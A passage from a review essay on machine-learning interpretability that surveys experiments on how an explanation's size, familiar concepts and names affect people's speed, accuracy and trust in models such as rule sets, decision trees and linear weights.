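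Even if simplicity is a sign of truth, it is useful only to someone who does not already know the truth. An astronomer has to infer the laws of planetary motion, but the reader without limits has the weights and can calculate what the model does on every input and after every change to its internals. This reader does not need simplicity to tell whether the straightforward explanation is true, because it is true by construction. The case for using simplicity as evidence is much stronger when something remains unknown, such as how a model that nobody has trained yet will behave. Simplicity also helps ordinary researchers, who can test only a small sample of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams who studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations that described incompatible mechanisms. When evidence is limited, simplicity may be a good reason to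 choose one of them.

A reader with unlimited memory and attention might also want an explanation to leave out whatever makes no difference. Erasmus and colleagues discuss an old example in which someone explains why some salt dissolved by saying that it was salt and that it was under a magic spell. They accept that this is still an explanation, but a markedly worse one, because the spell made no difference. It would have this fault however much the reader could remember. Leaving out irrelevant details usually shortens an explanation, so a reader who cared only about relevance would often end up with a simpler one anyway.

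The two defences of simplicity can also favour different interpretations of the same model. With enough applicants, the bank's long tree has a shorter total description than the short rule, so by that standard a reader with unlimited memory and attention should choose the tree. But the loan officer cannot hold the tree in mind, and may be better off with the short rule and a warning that it is wrong about one applicant in ten.

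## Experiments on how the size of an explanation affects people

If people understand a model by holding its parts in mind, they should take longer over larger explanations, make more mistakes with them, or both. Researchers have tested this by giving people explanations of different sizes. In some experiments, participants had to use the explanation, for instance to work out what the model would predict. In others, they only said which explanation they preferred or found more convincing. People may like an explanation they can't use well, so the two kinds of results should be considered separately.

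### Longer rules, new terms and repeated conditions

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations by hand about aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants read that a machine learning system had studied what an alien liked to eat in different situations. Each question showed them a few observations (for example, that it was the weekend and the alien was coughing), a recommended meal, and the rules behind the recommendation. They had to decide whether the meal agreed with the rules. A parallel version used the same logic but replaced the aliens with patients and the meals with medicines.

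One experiment varied length, with two, six or ten lines of rules and two or five terms in each line's conclusion. Another varied the number of newly defined terms, which the researchers called cognitive chunks, from one to five. For example, a set of rules might define "windy" as checking the news or coughing, then use it in later lines. Half of the questions spelled out such conditions wherever they applied instead of naming them. The last experiment varied how often the same conditions appeared in the rules, from once to five times.

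Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran similar experiments with two more tasks that asked participants to choose a meal that would satisfy the alien, and to say whether the alien's verdict on a meal would change if one observation changed. Both teams recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and excluded people who failed the practice questions, leaving 452 of 600 participants in the earlier study and 367 of 900 in the later one.

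The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new chunk | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Naming the chunks instead of spelling them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
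| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

Adding new chunks slowed people significantly in both versions of both studies, and so did naming the chunks. Extra lines slowed people significantly in both versions of the earlier study but only one version of the later one. Repetition had a significant effect only in the food version of the earlier study, and extra terms in the conclusions only in one version of the later study. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of rule-learning programs have worked hard to avoid repetition, and suggest they pay more attention to length and new concepts.

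In the later study, going from 2 lines to 10 added about 9 seconds, while going from one chunk to five added about 24. This is probably because readers could skip every line whose condition didn't match the observations, but the researchers had made every chunk necessary for the answer. Extra lines therefore increased the total size of the explanation, while extra chunks increased the number of steps for one case. These results suggest that the number of steps matters more than total size to someone deciding a single case. In the bank's balanced tree, for example, deciding one application takes only six of the 63 questions.

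Both teams had expected names to save time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that readers had to resolve two lines instead of one. The names were also arbitrary. A reader who groups letters into "CIA" already knows the CIA, but participants had to learn that a coughing alien means "windy", and they had little time to get used to it. The experiments therefore measured the burden of learning a new definition and provide little evidence about the benefit of using a familiar one.

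Accuracy changed much less than the time people took. In the medicine version of the earlier study, people made more mistakes as the rules got longer and fewer as the number of new chunks rose. The food version showed the same trends, but they were not significant after correction for the number of tests. In the later study, none of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully, which might explain why people made fewer mistakes when there were more new chunks.

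Neither study shows that larger explanations are harmless to accuracy in general. Both teams excluded the people most likely to make mistakes and told the remaining participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits or instructions to answer quickly. A loan officer with customers waiting works under conditions closer to those of the pilots than to those of the main experiments.

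Participants also rated the explanations, and they preferred shorter ones. In the earlier study, each extra line lowered the rating by between 0.17 and 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. In the later study, they found rules with more lines, terms or chunks harder to use. Lage and colleagues warn that their participants may have liked whatever let them finish sooner, because that meant a higher rate of pay.

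### Models with two or eight features

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a more familiar task, predicting the prices of apartments in New York. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The other kept those two weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

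Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw a black box that gave only predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception near the end, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the model was presented. They recruited 3,800 people across four experiments.

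In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw 12 more. About a fifth of them had no model and only estimated prices. For each of the 12 apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see two weights guessed the model's predictions best. People who could see eight guessed worst, even though they had all the information they needed to calculate the predictions exactly. They did worse than people with a black box, who could not see any weights. The researchers had not planned to compare these last two groups, but they found the same result in their second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten.

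In a pilot study, before seeing the model's predictions, people who had seen the two weights gave estimates that were closer to those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights and were using them to estimate prices themselves, which may explain why two weights were easier.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. But people who saw a model's two weights followed it no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. Their reported confidence in it was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, though the difference was not significant in the second experiment.

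The experiment used its last two apartments to test whether people noticed the model's mistakes. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both far too high. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price. But those who could see the weights estimated the apartment's actual price less accurately, and people who had worked without any model did better than either group.

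Visible weights made people worse at correcting the model's high price for the unusual apartment, even though the weights reveal exactly what is wrong with the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the display of numbers distracted people from the odd facts about the apartment, and that correctly guessing the model's price may have drawn their own estimates towards it. The later experiments fit this account. In the third, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates for all 12 apartments before they saw any model, and visible weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 participants, some also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when there was one.

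The number of features had little to do with this failure. In the fourth experiment, showing the weights did harm even though every participant had the two-feature model, and two weights fit in working memory by any estimate. So an explanation can be small enough to remember and still distract people from the case it is meant to explain.

The two-feature and eight-feature models also differed in more than size. The longer model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to correct for the overlap between that number and the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. In Lipton's flu model, too, the sign of one weight depends on which other inputs are present. Some of the trouble people had with eight weights may therefore have come from a weight that made no sense to them.

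*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether the number of features in an explanation affected how well people could tell which model was more accurate. The estimated effect was close to zero (0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06). A shorter explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them judge how accurate the model is.

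### Lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations made of named concepts in photographs. Each explanation gives every concept a weight and adds up the weights of those that appear in the picture. One of their examples uses 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), sky (+1.3) and sofa (−1.3), to explain why a network labelled a picture "bedroom".

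The experiment had 125 participants in four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. The fourth saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each possible answer. For each of ten photographs, people in the concept groups marked which of the listed concepts they could see, and the software used their answers to calculate a score for each of four scenes. Participants then chose the scene they thought the model would predict.

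| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the picture that people recognised | 71.7 per cent | 61.0 per cent | 56.8 per cent | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 seconds | 27.5 seconds | 46.2 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Accuracy in predicting the model | 64.8 per cent | 63.2 per cent | 63.6 per cent | 60.0 per cent |

With longer lists, people took more time but missed more of the concepts. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept in a list of 8 and 1.4 seconds in a list of 32, so they may have been looking less carefully. Their accuracy in predicting the model's output hardly changed, and was barely better than with example pictures. Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

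The flat accuracy does not show that people can combine 32 weights in their heads, because software did the arithmetic for the concept groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues took the scene that scored highest, given the concepts a participant had marked, as that participant's answer. They chose photographs for which marking every concept correctly would always lead to the model's answer, so the mistakes came from failing to recognise concepts. With a longer list, each missed concept may have mattered less to the total.

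In the second part of the study, participants saw a chart of how many of the model's predictions an explanation would account for if it had 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the size they liked best. Sixteen concepts was the choice of 33 per cent, while 28 per cent chose 8, 21 per cent chose 32 and 6 per cent chose 64. One participant reasoned that 16 was nearly as good as the larger numbers. Others chose the most correct explanation, whatever its length.

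From these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper bound of 32 concepts. The bound is better read as a limit on people's tolerance than on their ability, because predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody tried the recognition task with 64. It is still useful to designers, because many published explanations far exceed it. The bird classifier by Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, and checking them all for one photograph would take more than two and a half minutes at 1.4 seconds each.

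### The cognitive window

In these experiments, a larger explanation mostly cost people time. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked when an explanation makes people worse at a task than they would be without it. They measured its effect as

E_ex = C_ex − C

where C_ex is the accuracy of people who studied some examples together with an explanation, and C is the accuracy of people who studied the examples alone. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is positive and harmful if it is negative.

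They proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which, like Michie's human window, limits both the size of a program and the work of running it.

One limit concerns learning. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules, and that they can search only so many. Their explanations came from logic programs, which consist of clauses, each stating that a conclusion holds if certain conditions do. To build a clause, the learner picks one of m templates. Each template has a slot for the conclusion and at most j slots for conditions, and the learner fills each slot with one of p predicates, such as "is a legal move". There are therefore at most m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. If everyone in a group can understand at most n clauses, the largest space of programs the group can handle is

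B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

The calculation for one group used m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, which allows 32 different clauses. There are then 1,024 possible programs of two clauses, about a million of four clauses and about 34 billion of seven. Picking one clause out of 32 takes 5 bits, so a program of two clauses takes 10 bits and a program of four takes 20. This limit is therefore a maximum description length in one particular code.

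The other limit concerns applying a rule once someone has learned it. Every variable costs 1, and every constant costs as many units as it has characters. An expression that combines several items costs 1 more than the items together. A noughts-and-crosses board, for example, is an expression with nine one-character squares, so it costs 10. The cost of answering a query q with program P is the sum over everything the program evaluates on the way:

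Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t), for all t in S(P, q)

Here C(t) is the cost of one evaluated item, and S(P, q) is the set of all of them. Finding one legal move in noughts and crosses costs 34:

| Evaluated item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The query, a move from the present board to an unknown one | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| The answer, a move from the present board to a particular new one | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| The value "true", which ends the evaluation | 1 |
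| Total | 34 |

Ai and colleagues compare this cost with that of solving the same problem using as few basic predicates as possible. For noughts and crosses, these predicates are the legal moves and the test for a win. They predict that an explanation will do harm if its rule comes from a space larger than B, and that it will not help if the cost of running its rule is at least as high as that of the basic solution.

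In their first trials, the researchers used ordinary noughts and crosses with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the younger children seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. It has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but few people would recognise it.

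Participants answered 15 questions about which move to make, studied nine training positions with the correct moves, and then answered 15 more questions. One group also got explanations of those positions in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from a program that learned the game. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

The explanations helped in positions that the player could win in two moves (p = 0.028). The rule was to choose a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair means holding two of the three places needed for a win, with the third still free. Recognising pairs saves a player from working through every reply. In positions that the player could win in one move, the explanations made no difference, as predicted, because following the rule took no less work than looking for a winning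 move. The rule for wins in three moves had seven clauses when written out in full. People did worse on these positions after the explanations (p = 0.005), and Ai and colleagues conclude that they would have been better off learning alone.

The trial is good evidence that a correct explanation can do harm, but weak evidence for exactly how many clauses people can handle. Ai and colleagues estimated two for online workers and four for students from how much of the three-move rule participants could describe afterwards in the same trials, and didn't set these limits in advance and then test them. Only one rule exceeded the limit on learning, and it also belonged to the hardest positions, so something else about those positions might have made the explanations confusing. A separate analysis of students covered nine people, only two of whom had learned without explanations.

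### Small and large trees and weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, varied the size of explanations in an experiment with 340 people. Participants saw six attributes of a wine or a mushroom and had to predict how an AI system would classify it. Some had an explanation made of weights, some had a decision tree, and others alternated between the two. The smaller explanations had three weights or a tree of depth two, and the larger ones had six weights or a tree of depth three. After 40 of these questions, participants answered 40 more in which they had to change one attribute so that the system would give a different answer.

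Size had no significant effect on accuracy in either task, and the researchers left it out of the rest of their analysis. The form of the explanation did affect accuracy. When people could see the tree, they predicted the system's answer correctly 78.7 per cent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wine, but both figures fell to 63.9 per cent when they could not. Accuracy did not drop significantly for people who had learned weights, and on wine questions without the explanation they did better (72.3 per cent) than people who had learned a tree. Attempts to change the system's answer for wine succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with a tree.

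This result only mildly challenges the idea that size matters, because the difference in size was small. A tree of depth three requires at most one more question about each case than a tree of depth two. The experiment also had about 28 people for each combination of data, form and size, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But it does show that explanations of similar size can differ in how easy they are to remember. People remembered the list of weights more easily than the tree, although the tree was sometimes more useful when they could look at it.

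### Which rules people find convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues collected opinions instead of measuring performance. Over five experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 judgments of rules that learning programs had produced. The rules predicted traffic deaths in different countries, the quality of life in cities, the ratings of films, and whether mushrooms were poisonous. The researchers paired each short rule with a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores.

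Participants said which rule in each pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. They did not have to apply the rules or check whether they were true. The experiment on length produced 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs. The table gives the correlation between preference and length as Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive where people favoured longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Judgments | Correlation with length | After a check on the meaning of "and" |
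|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of life | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The correlations for traffic and films were not significantly different from zero. People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and they did not prefer shorter rules for any of the four topics.

Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include people who are only one or the other. A reader who understands a rule this way will think each added condition makes it apply to more cases, when it actually makes it apply to fewer. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore added test questions that people could pass only by reading "and" as requiring both conditions. The preference disappeared for cities but remained for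 mushrooms. The new questions also made the entry quiz much harder. For mushrooms, 44 per cent of people failed it, compared with 13 per cent before, so the people who remained may have differed from the original group in other ways too.

Details may also persuade people by making a description seem to fit better. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description fit Linda better but made it less likely to be true. Similarly, a rule that lists four properties of an edible mushroom may sound more like a description of one than a shorter rule does.

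People also paid little attention to how much evidence supported a rule. In a third experiment, participants were told how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. They tended to prefer rules that were right more often (τ = 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference (τ = −0.08). In one pair, a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent. A longer rule, restricted to English-language films released in 2010, was right for 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. With only 55 films, a difference of one percentage point is no evidence that the longer rule is more accurate. Longer rules often apply to fewer cases and are right slightly more often, so readers who ignore the number of cases will tend to favour them.

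### Whether the results conflict

The clearest apparent conflict is that participants in the alien experiments gave longer rules worse ratings, while those in the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues did not. But people in the alien experiments had just worked through the rules and were rating how easy they were to use, whereas the others were rating how believable a rule sounded, which they could do without using it. A person can find a long rule both tiresome and convincing. A loan officer, for example, might find a refusal that cites five problems with an application more persuasive than one that cites a single missed payment, but take longer to check it.

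Prior knowledge may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment conditions, which they were expected to know about, and smaller models easier when it was contact lenses. In a study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because the rules were too short. They preferred an explanation that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every attribute. The alien experiments removed prior knowledge on purpose, so people may dislike long explanations less in fields they know well than those experiments suggest.

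The experiments on performance are more consistent than they first appear. Larger explanations usually took longer to use, but they rarely reduced accuracy when people could take their time and keep the explanation in view. In most of the exceptions, people either couldn't see the explanation or had to do more than look at it. Players of the Island Game had to recall a seven-clause rule after training ended, and participants who could see eight weights still had to combine eight numbers to estimate a price. This is roughly what one would expect if working memory is the limit and notes or a screen can reduce the load on it. Preferring the smaller of two manageable explanations requires the extra premise that it takes less effort or leads to fewer mistakes. The experiments provide decent support for the claim about effort but much less for the one about mistakes.

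These experiments do not show that any particular number of parts is the limit. Most compared only two or three sizes, and the regressions in the alien studies assumed that each added line or chunk has the same effect, so they could not have detected a sudden failure at four or seven items. The figure of 32 concepts from Ramaswamy and colleagues is not evidence against such small limits either, because their participants dealt with the concepts one at a time and left the adding to the software. Finding a limit would require testing many sizes, making people combine the parts themselves, and comparing results with the explanation visible and hidden.

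The experiments also mostly held faithfulness fixed, which was necessary to isolate the effect of size. In practice, a longer interpretation is often longer because it describes the model better. Ramaswamy and colleagues let participants choose between simplicity and correctness, and most were willing to read more than the minimum to get a more correct explanation. But participants were only stating a preference about a chart, so this doesn't show whether the loan officer would make better decisions with the tree that matches the classifier on 99 of 100 applicants or the short rule that matches it on 90.

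It is also unclear what the experimenters should have counted. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that simplicity should be measured in the concepts a user has, and that switching to a simpler type of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The results on new chunks fit this view. At least in the study by Lage and colleagues, an unfamiliar term burdened readers several times as much as another line of rules, so a count that treats each as one part would misjudge which explanation is harder to use.

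## Experiments on how familiar concepts and names affect people

In the alien experiments, newly defined terms such as "windy" slowed people down, but the participants had not known those terms beforehand. To measure the effect of familiar terms, researchers have to keep the structure of the material fixed and change only its meaning to the reader. Psychologists ran such experiments in the 1990s to study how people learn new categories.

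### Learning a category with relevant knowledge

Pazzani (1990), in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, showed 88 students photographs of a person with a balloon. The photographs varied in the balloon's size (small or large) and color (yellow or purple), the person's age (adult or child), and what the person was doing (stretching the balloon or dipping it in water). Some students decided which photographs were examples of an "alpha", while others predicted whether the person would manage to inflate the balloon. After each guess, they turned the page and saw the answer.

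The correct rule was "small and yellow" for some students in each group and "an adult or stretching" for the rest. Both rules have two conditions, but earlier research had found that people learn rules with "and" more easily than rules with "or". Students continued until they got six trials in a row right or reached the limit of 50. The table gives the trial number of their last mistake, averaged across students.

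| Rule | Students looking for an "alpha" | Students predicting inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| An adult or stretching | 30.8 | 9.4 |

The "or" rule was harder for students looking for an alpha, but much easier for students predicting whether a balloon would inflate. The students in the bottom row all saw the same photographs and learned the same rule, so no structural criterion could predict the difference between 30.8 and 9.4. That difference comes from one line in the instructions and from the feedback, which showed either a card or a picture of the balloon afterwards.

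Knowing about balloons probably helped students by leaving them fewer rules to consider. With four attributes that each have two values, there are 24 rules of the form "X and Y" and 24 of the form "X or Y". A student who expected adults and stretching to matter could start with just two, "adult and stretching" and "adult or stretching", but would still have to learn which was correct. The students who predicted inflation but had to learn "small and yellow" were looking at the wrong attributes. They needed 11.1 more trials than students who learned the same rule for an alpha, just short of the 11.8 that Pazzani's test required for significance.

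These students had to discover a rule rather than being given one, as the reader of an interpretation is. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether someone could work out a model's behaviour from examples than about whether they could follow a written explanation of it.

Murphy and Allopenna (1994), in *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept-Learning*, distinguished whether features are meaningful individually from whether common knowledge connects them. Some of their categories had meaningless features, some had meaningful features from unrelated domains, and some had meaningful features that common knowledge connects. People learned the categories with connected features best. When the features were unconnected, it made little difference whether they were meaningful.

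In another of their experiments, one category of vehicles had features such as "drives on glaciers", "made in Norway" and "heavily insulated", and the other had features suited to the jungle. People learned to tell the two apart after an average of 2.5 rounds of examples. When the researchers mixed the same features so that neither category had a theme, they needed 4.1. In a third experiment, features from a single domain were no easier to learn than features from different domains unless something else connected them.

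This is a problem for most of the meaning-based measures in use. Network Dissection and the scores for sparse autoencoder labels grade each part separately, so an interpretation could have an accurate label on every part and still be a list of unrelated things. If Murphy and Allopenna's results carry over, such labels would do little to help a person learn what the model does. Hume and Pazzani likewise found in *Learning Sets of Related Concepts* that people learned a set of concepts faster and with fewer errors when the concepts were logically consistent with one another, and that sharing the same relevant features was not enough to produce this benefit.

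However, even a few connections to a familiar theme can make a category much easier to learn. In *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge* (Kaplan and Murphy, 2000), people learned categories in which each example had one feature related to a theme and five that were not. In one experiment, they needed 2.67 rounds, compared with 5.00 for people learning categories without a theme. They were also no slower than the other group at classifying the five kinds of unrelated feature, so the theme did not distract them from those features.

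### Names for concepts that a program invents

Some learning programs shorten their rules by inventing a concept and using it in several places. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of checking whether an odd number of attributes are true. With five attributes, this takes 16 rules that use only the attributes, or eight that can also use three invented concepts. With ten attributes, it takes 512 rules without invented concepts and 18 with them. But the program has no meaningful names for these concepts, so a reader may see "p1" where a person would have written "parent".

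In *How does predicate invention affect human comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017) tested whether familiar names and an invented concept help people understand four small programs. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, but each called its relation "p". The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in logic programming. Some saw the words "mother" and "father" and a family tree with ordinary names, while others saw "q1" and "q2" and a tree with two-letter codes. Two of each student's four programs included an invented concept, p1, which meant "parent". Defining great-grandparent takes three rules with p1, rather than the eight needed to cover every combination of mothers and fathers.

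Students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the relation p held between two people in the tree. They also had to say what p meant, some before answering the questions and some after.

Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that students who saw "mother" and "father" were not consistently faster than those who saw "q1" and "q2", and that encouraging students to think of names did not help either. The invented concept p seemed to raise scores only for great-grandparent, among students who saw the unfamiliar names and described p afterwards, and the evidence for this was weak (p-value 0.09). Students who correctly said what p meant answered more questions correctly, but this does not show that the name helped, because anyone who understands a program can both name it and answer questions about it.

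The result is also only weak evidence that names are useless, because changing the names did not hide the meaning. Most students who saw "q1" and "q2" still described the relations in family terms. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote down their own names for the concepts before answering, without being asked. The students seem to have supplied the familiar concepts themselves.

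A follow-up experiment with 43 students hid the meaning better. The researchers turned "grandparent" into a problem with the same logical structure in an imaginary chemistry. Of the 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After they read four rules that a learning program had found, their average rose to 5.24. Practice explains little of this, because another 21 students who read the rules without first trying to work out the rule themselves averaged 4.33.

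Everyone knows what a grandparent is, but almost nobody recognised the relation in this form. The students could still apply a short set of rules about it fairly well, as a clerk could apply the bank's short rule written in symbols.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, asked whether a program could make a concept familiar by teaching it first. They taught people with no background in programming two tasks, merging two ordered sequences into one and sorting an unordered sequence. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, repeatedly merges short ordered sequences into longer ones, so someone who can merge already knows a large part of it.

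People did better when they learned merging before sorting than in the opposite order. They also rediscovered strategies that divide a problem into smaller ones and combine the solutions. Those who had also studied explanations from a learning program adapted their strategies and performed better.

Ai and colleagues suggest that people who know the first concept have fewer possible definitions of the second to search through. The formula behind the cognitive window can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. Suppose a definition of sorting has five clauses, three of which define merging. With the numbers used for the Island Game, there are 32 possible clauses, and so about 34 million five-clause programs. A person who already knows how to merge has one more predicate to choose from, which raises the number of possible clauses to 108. But that person has only two clauses left to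 find, so there are 11,664 possible programs.

Unlike the participants in the alien experiments, these people had practised the new concept before they needed it. An interpretation with unfamiliar concepts could likewise become easier to use for someone who works with it every day, but not for a customer who sees it once.

### Names in computer code

Renaming a variable does not change what a program does, so computer code is a convenient way to test how names affect people. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson took six short pieces of Java code from popular software and made versions with the variable names replaced by a, b, c and so on. They asked nine professional developers to explain what each piece did, showing them some pieces with the original names and others with letters. When a developer started with letters, the researchers restored the original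 names in stages.

For three of the six pieces, developers understood the original version significantly faster. For the other three there was no significant difference, and Avidan and Feitelson found that the original names were poor or even misleading. Misleading names could be worse than single letters, because they led developers to the wrong conclusion about what the code did. The study is too small to show how often this happens, and the researchers identified the bad names only after seeing the results. But competent programmers had written those names for other people to read, so the warning is realistic.

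Labels for features in a neural network carry the same risk. A loan officer who sees a feature labeled "financially insecure" has no warning that it is actually active for renters, whereas the label "A9" would make it clear that the feature's meaning hasn't been given.

How much names help also depends on the task. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 developers found logic errors in a program about 14 per cent faster when the variables had longer, more descriptive names. The advantage disappeared when they looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a person can find without understanding the code.

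### How familiar terms can mislead

A model can be more accurate than another but have less meaningful parts. Topic models describe a document as a mixture of topics, each of which is a list of words with probabilities. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, gave people the word intrusion test on topics from three types of model, trained on newspaper and encyclopaedia articles. The type that generally predicted new text best had the topics people found hardest to understand. Someone who chose a model for its coherent topics could therefore get a worse description of the documents.

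People may also reject an accurate rule because it conflicts with what they expect. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) found that medical experts were more willing to accept rules in which every condition pointed in the expected direction. A lending rule that counted high income as a reason to refuse a loan would fail this standard. Pazzani and his co-authors changed a learning program to ignore conditions that usually go with the opposite outcome.

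Removing unexpected conditions is sensible if they are accidents of a small data set. But it could also have removed the statement that asthma lowered the risk of death from pneumonia, which doctors needed to see. Constraining a model in this way before anyone uses it is safer than constraining an explanation of a model already in use, because constraining the explanation only hides what the model does.

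Familiar terms can make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate. In earlier work that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people rated several rules about the quality of life in cities. They gave high ratings to the rule that a city scores well if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, but low ratings to one about cities where musicians had made records and at least 22 companies were based. Both rules distinguished good cities from bad ones well, and neither conflicted with what people knew.

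Fürnkranz and colleagues then asked a separate group how relevant individual conditions or attributes seemed, and compared the answers with the preferences from their experiment on rule length. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule containing the most relevant-looking condition (τ = 0.31). For mushrooms, they tended to prefer the rule containing the most relevant-looking attribute (τ = 0.27), but the average relevance of a rule's attributes had a slight negative correlation with preference (τ = −0.11). One condition that sounds right may therefore be enough to make people accept a rule. However, the ratings for mushrooms came from only 31 people, and there was no such effect for traffic deaths.

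Tversky and Kahneman thought people made the mistake about Linda because they judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles their idea of a typical case. About 85 per cent of participants made the mistake, and people with statistical training made it too.

Medical experts also found rules more plausible when researchers listed "supporting factors" with them. These factors differed between the groups of patients but were not part of the rule. They may help a doctor who wants to learn about the disease. But if the rule is the model, the factors play no part in its decisions, so listing them makes the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

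The evidence that people favour rules because they recognise the terms is much weaker. In one example of the recognition heuristic, people guess that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard of it, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. A long rule is more likely to include a term the reader recognises, so the heuristic could lead people to prefer long rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how recognisable each condition was by measuring how central its article was in the network of links between Wikipedia pages, and found no significant relationship with people's preferences. This measure is only a rough substitute for asking people what they recognise, so the question remains open.

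People also seem to trust rules whose conditions belong together. They would accept that a city is pleasant if it has been a European Capital of Culture and has many book publishers, but they would be less convinced if the second condition were about the number of airlines founded there. This matches what Murphy and Allopenna found about learning. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that a learning program can be made to prefer such rules without losing much accuracy, by measuring how closely the words are related in a dictionary-like database.

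The program can do this because many rules often make nearly the same predictions. For example, latitude, longitude, population and area can all separate the parts of France in Europe from those overseas, so the program can choose a pair that sounds natural together. If the bank will make decisions with the rule itself, it may as well choose the coherent one. But if the rule is supposed to explain an existing network, the coherent one may be wrong. If the network relies on latitude and population, for instance, a rule about latitude and longitude misdescribes how it works, even if the rule closely matches the network's outputs.

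### Whether familiar concepts let people handle more

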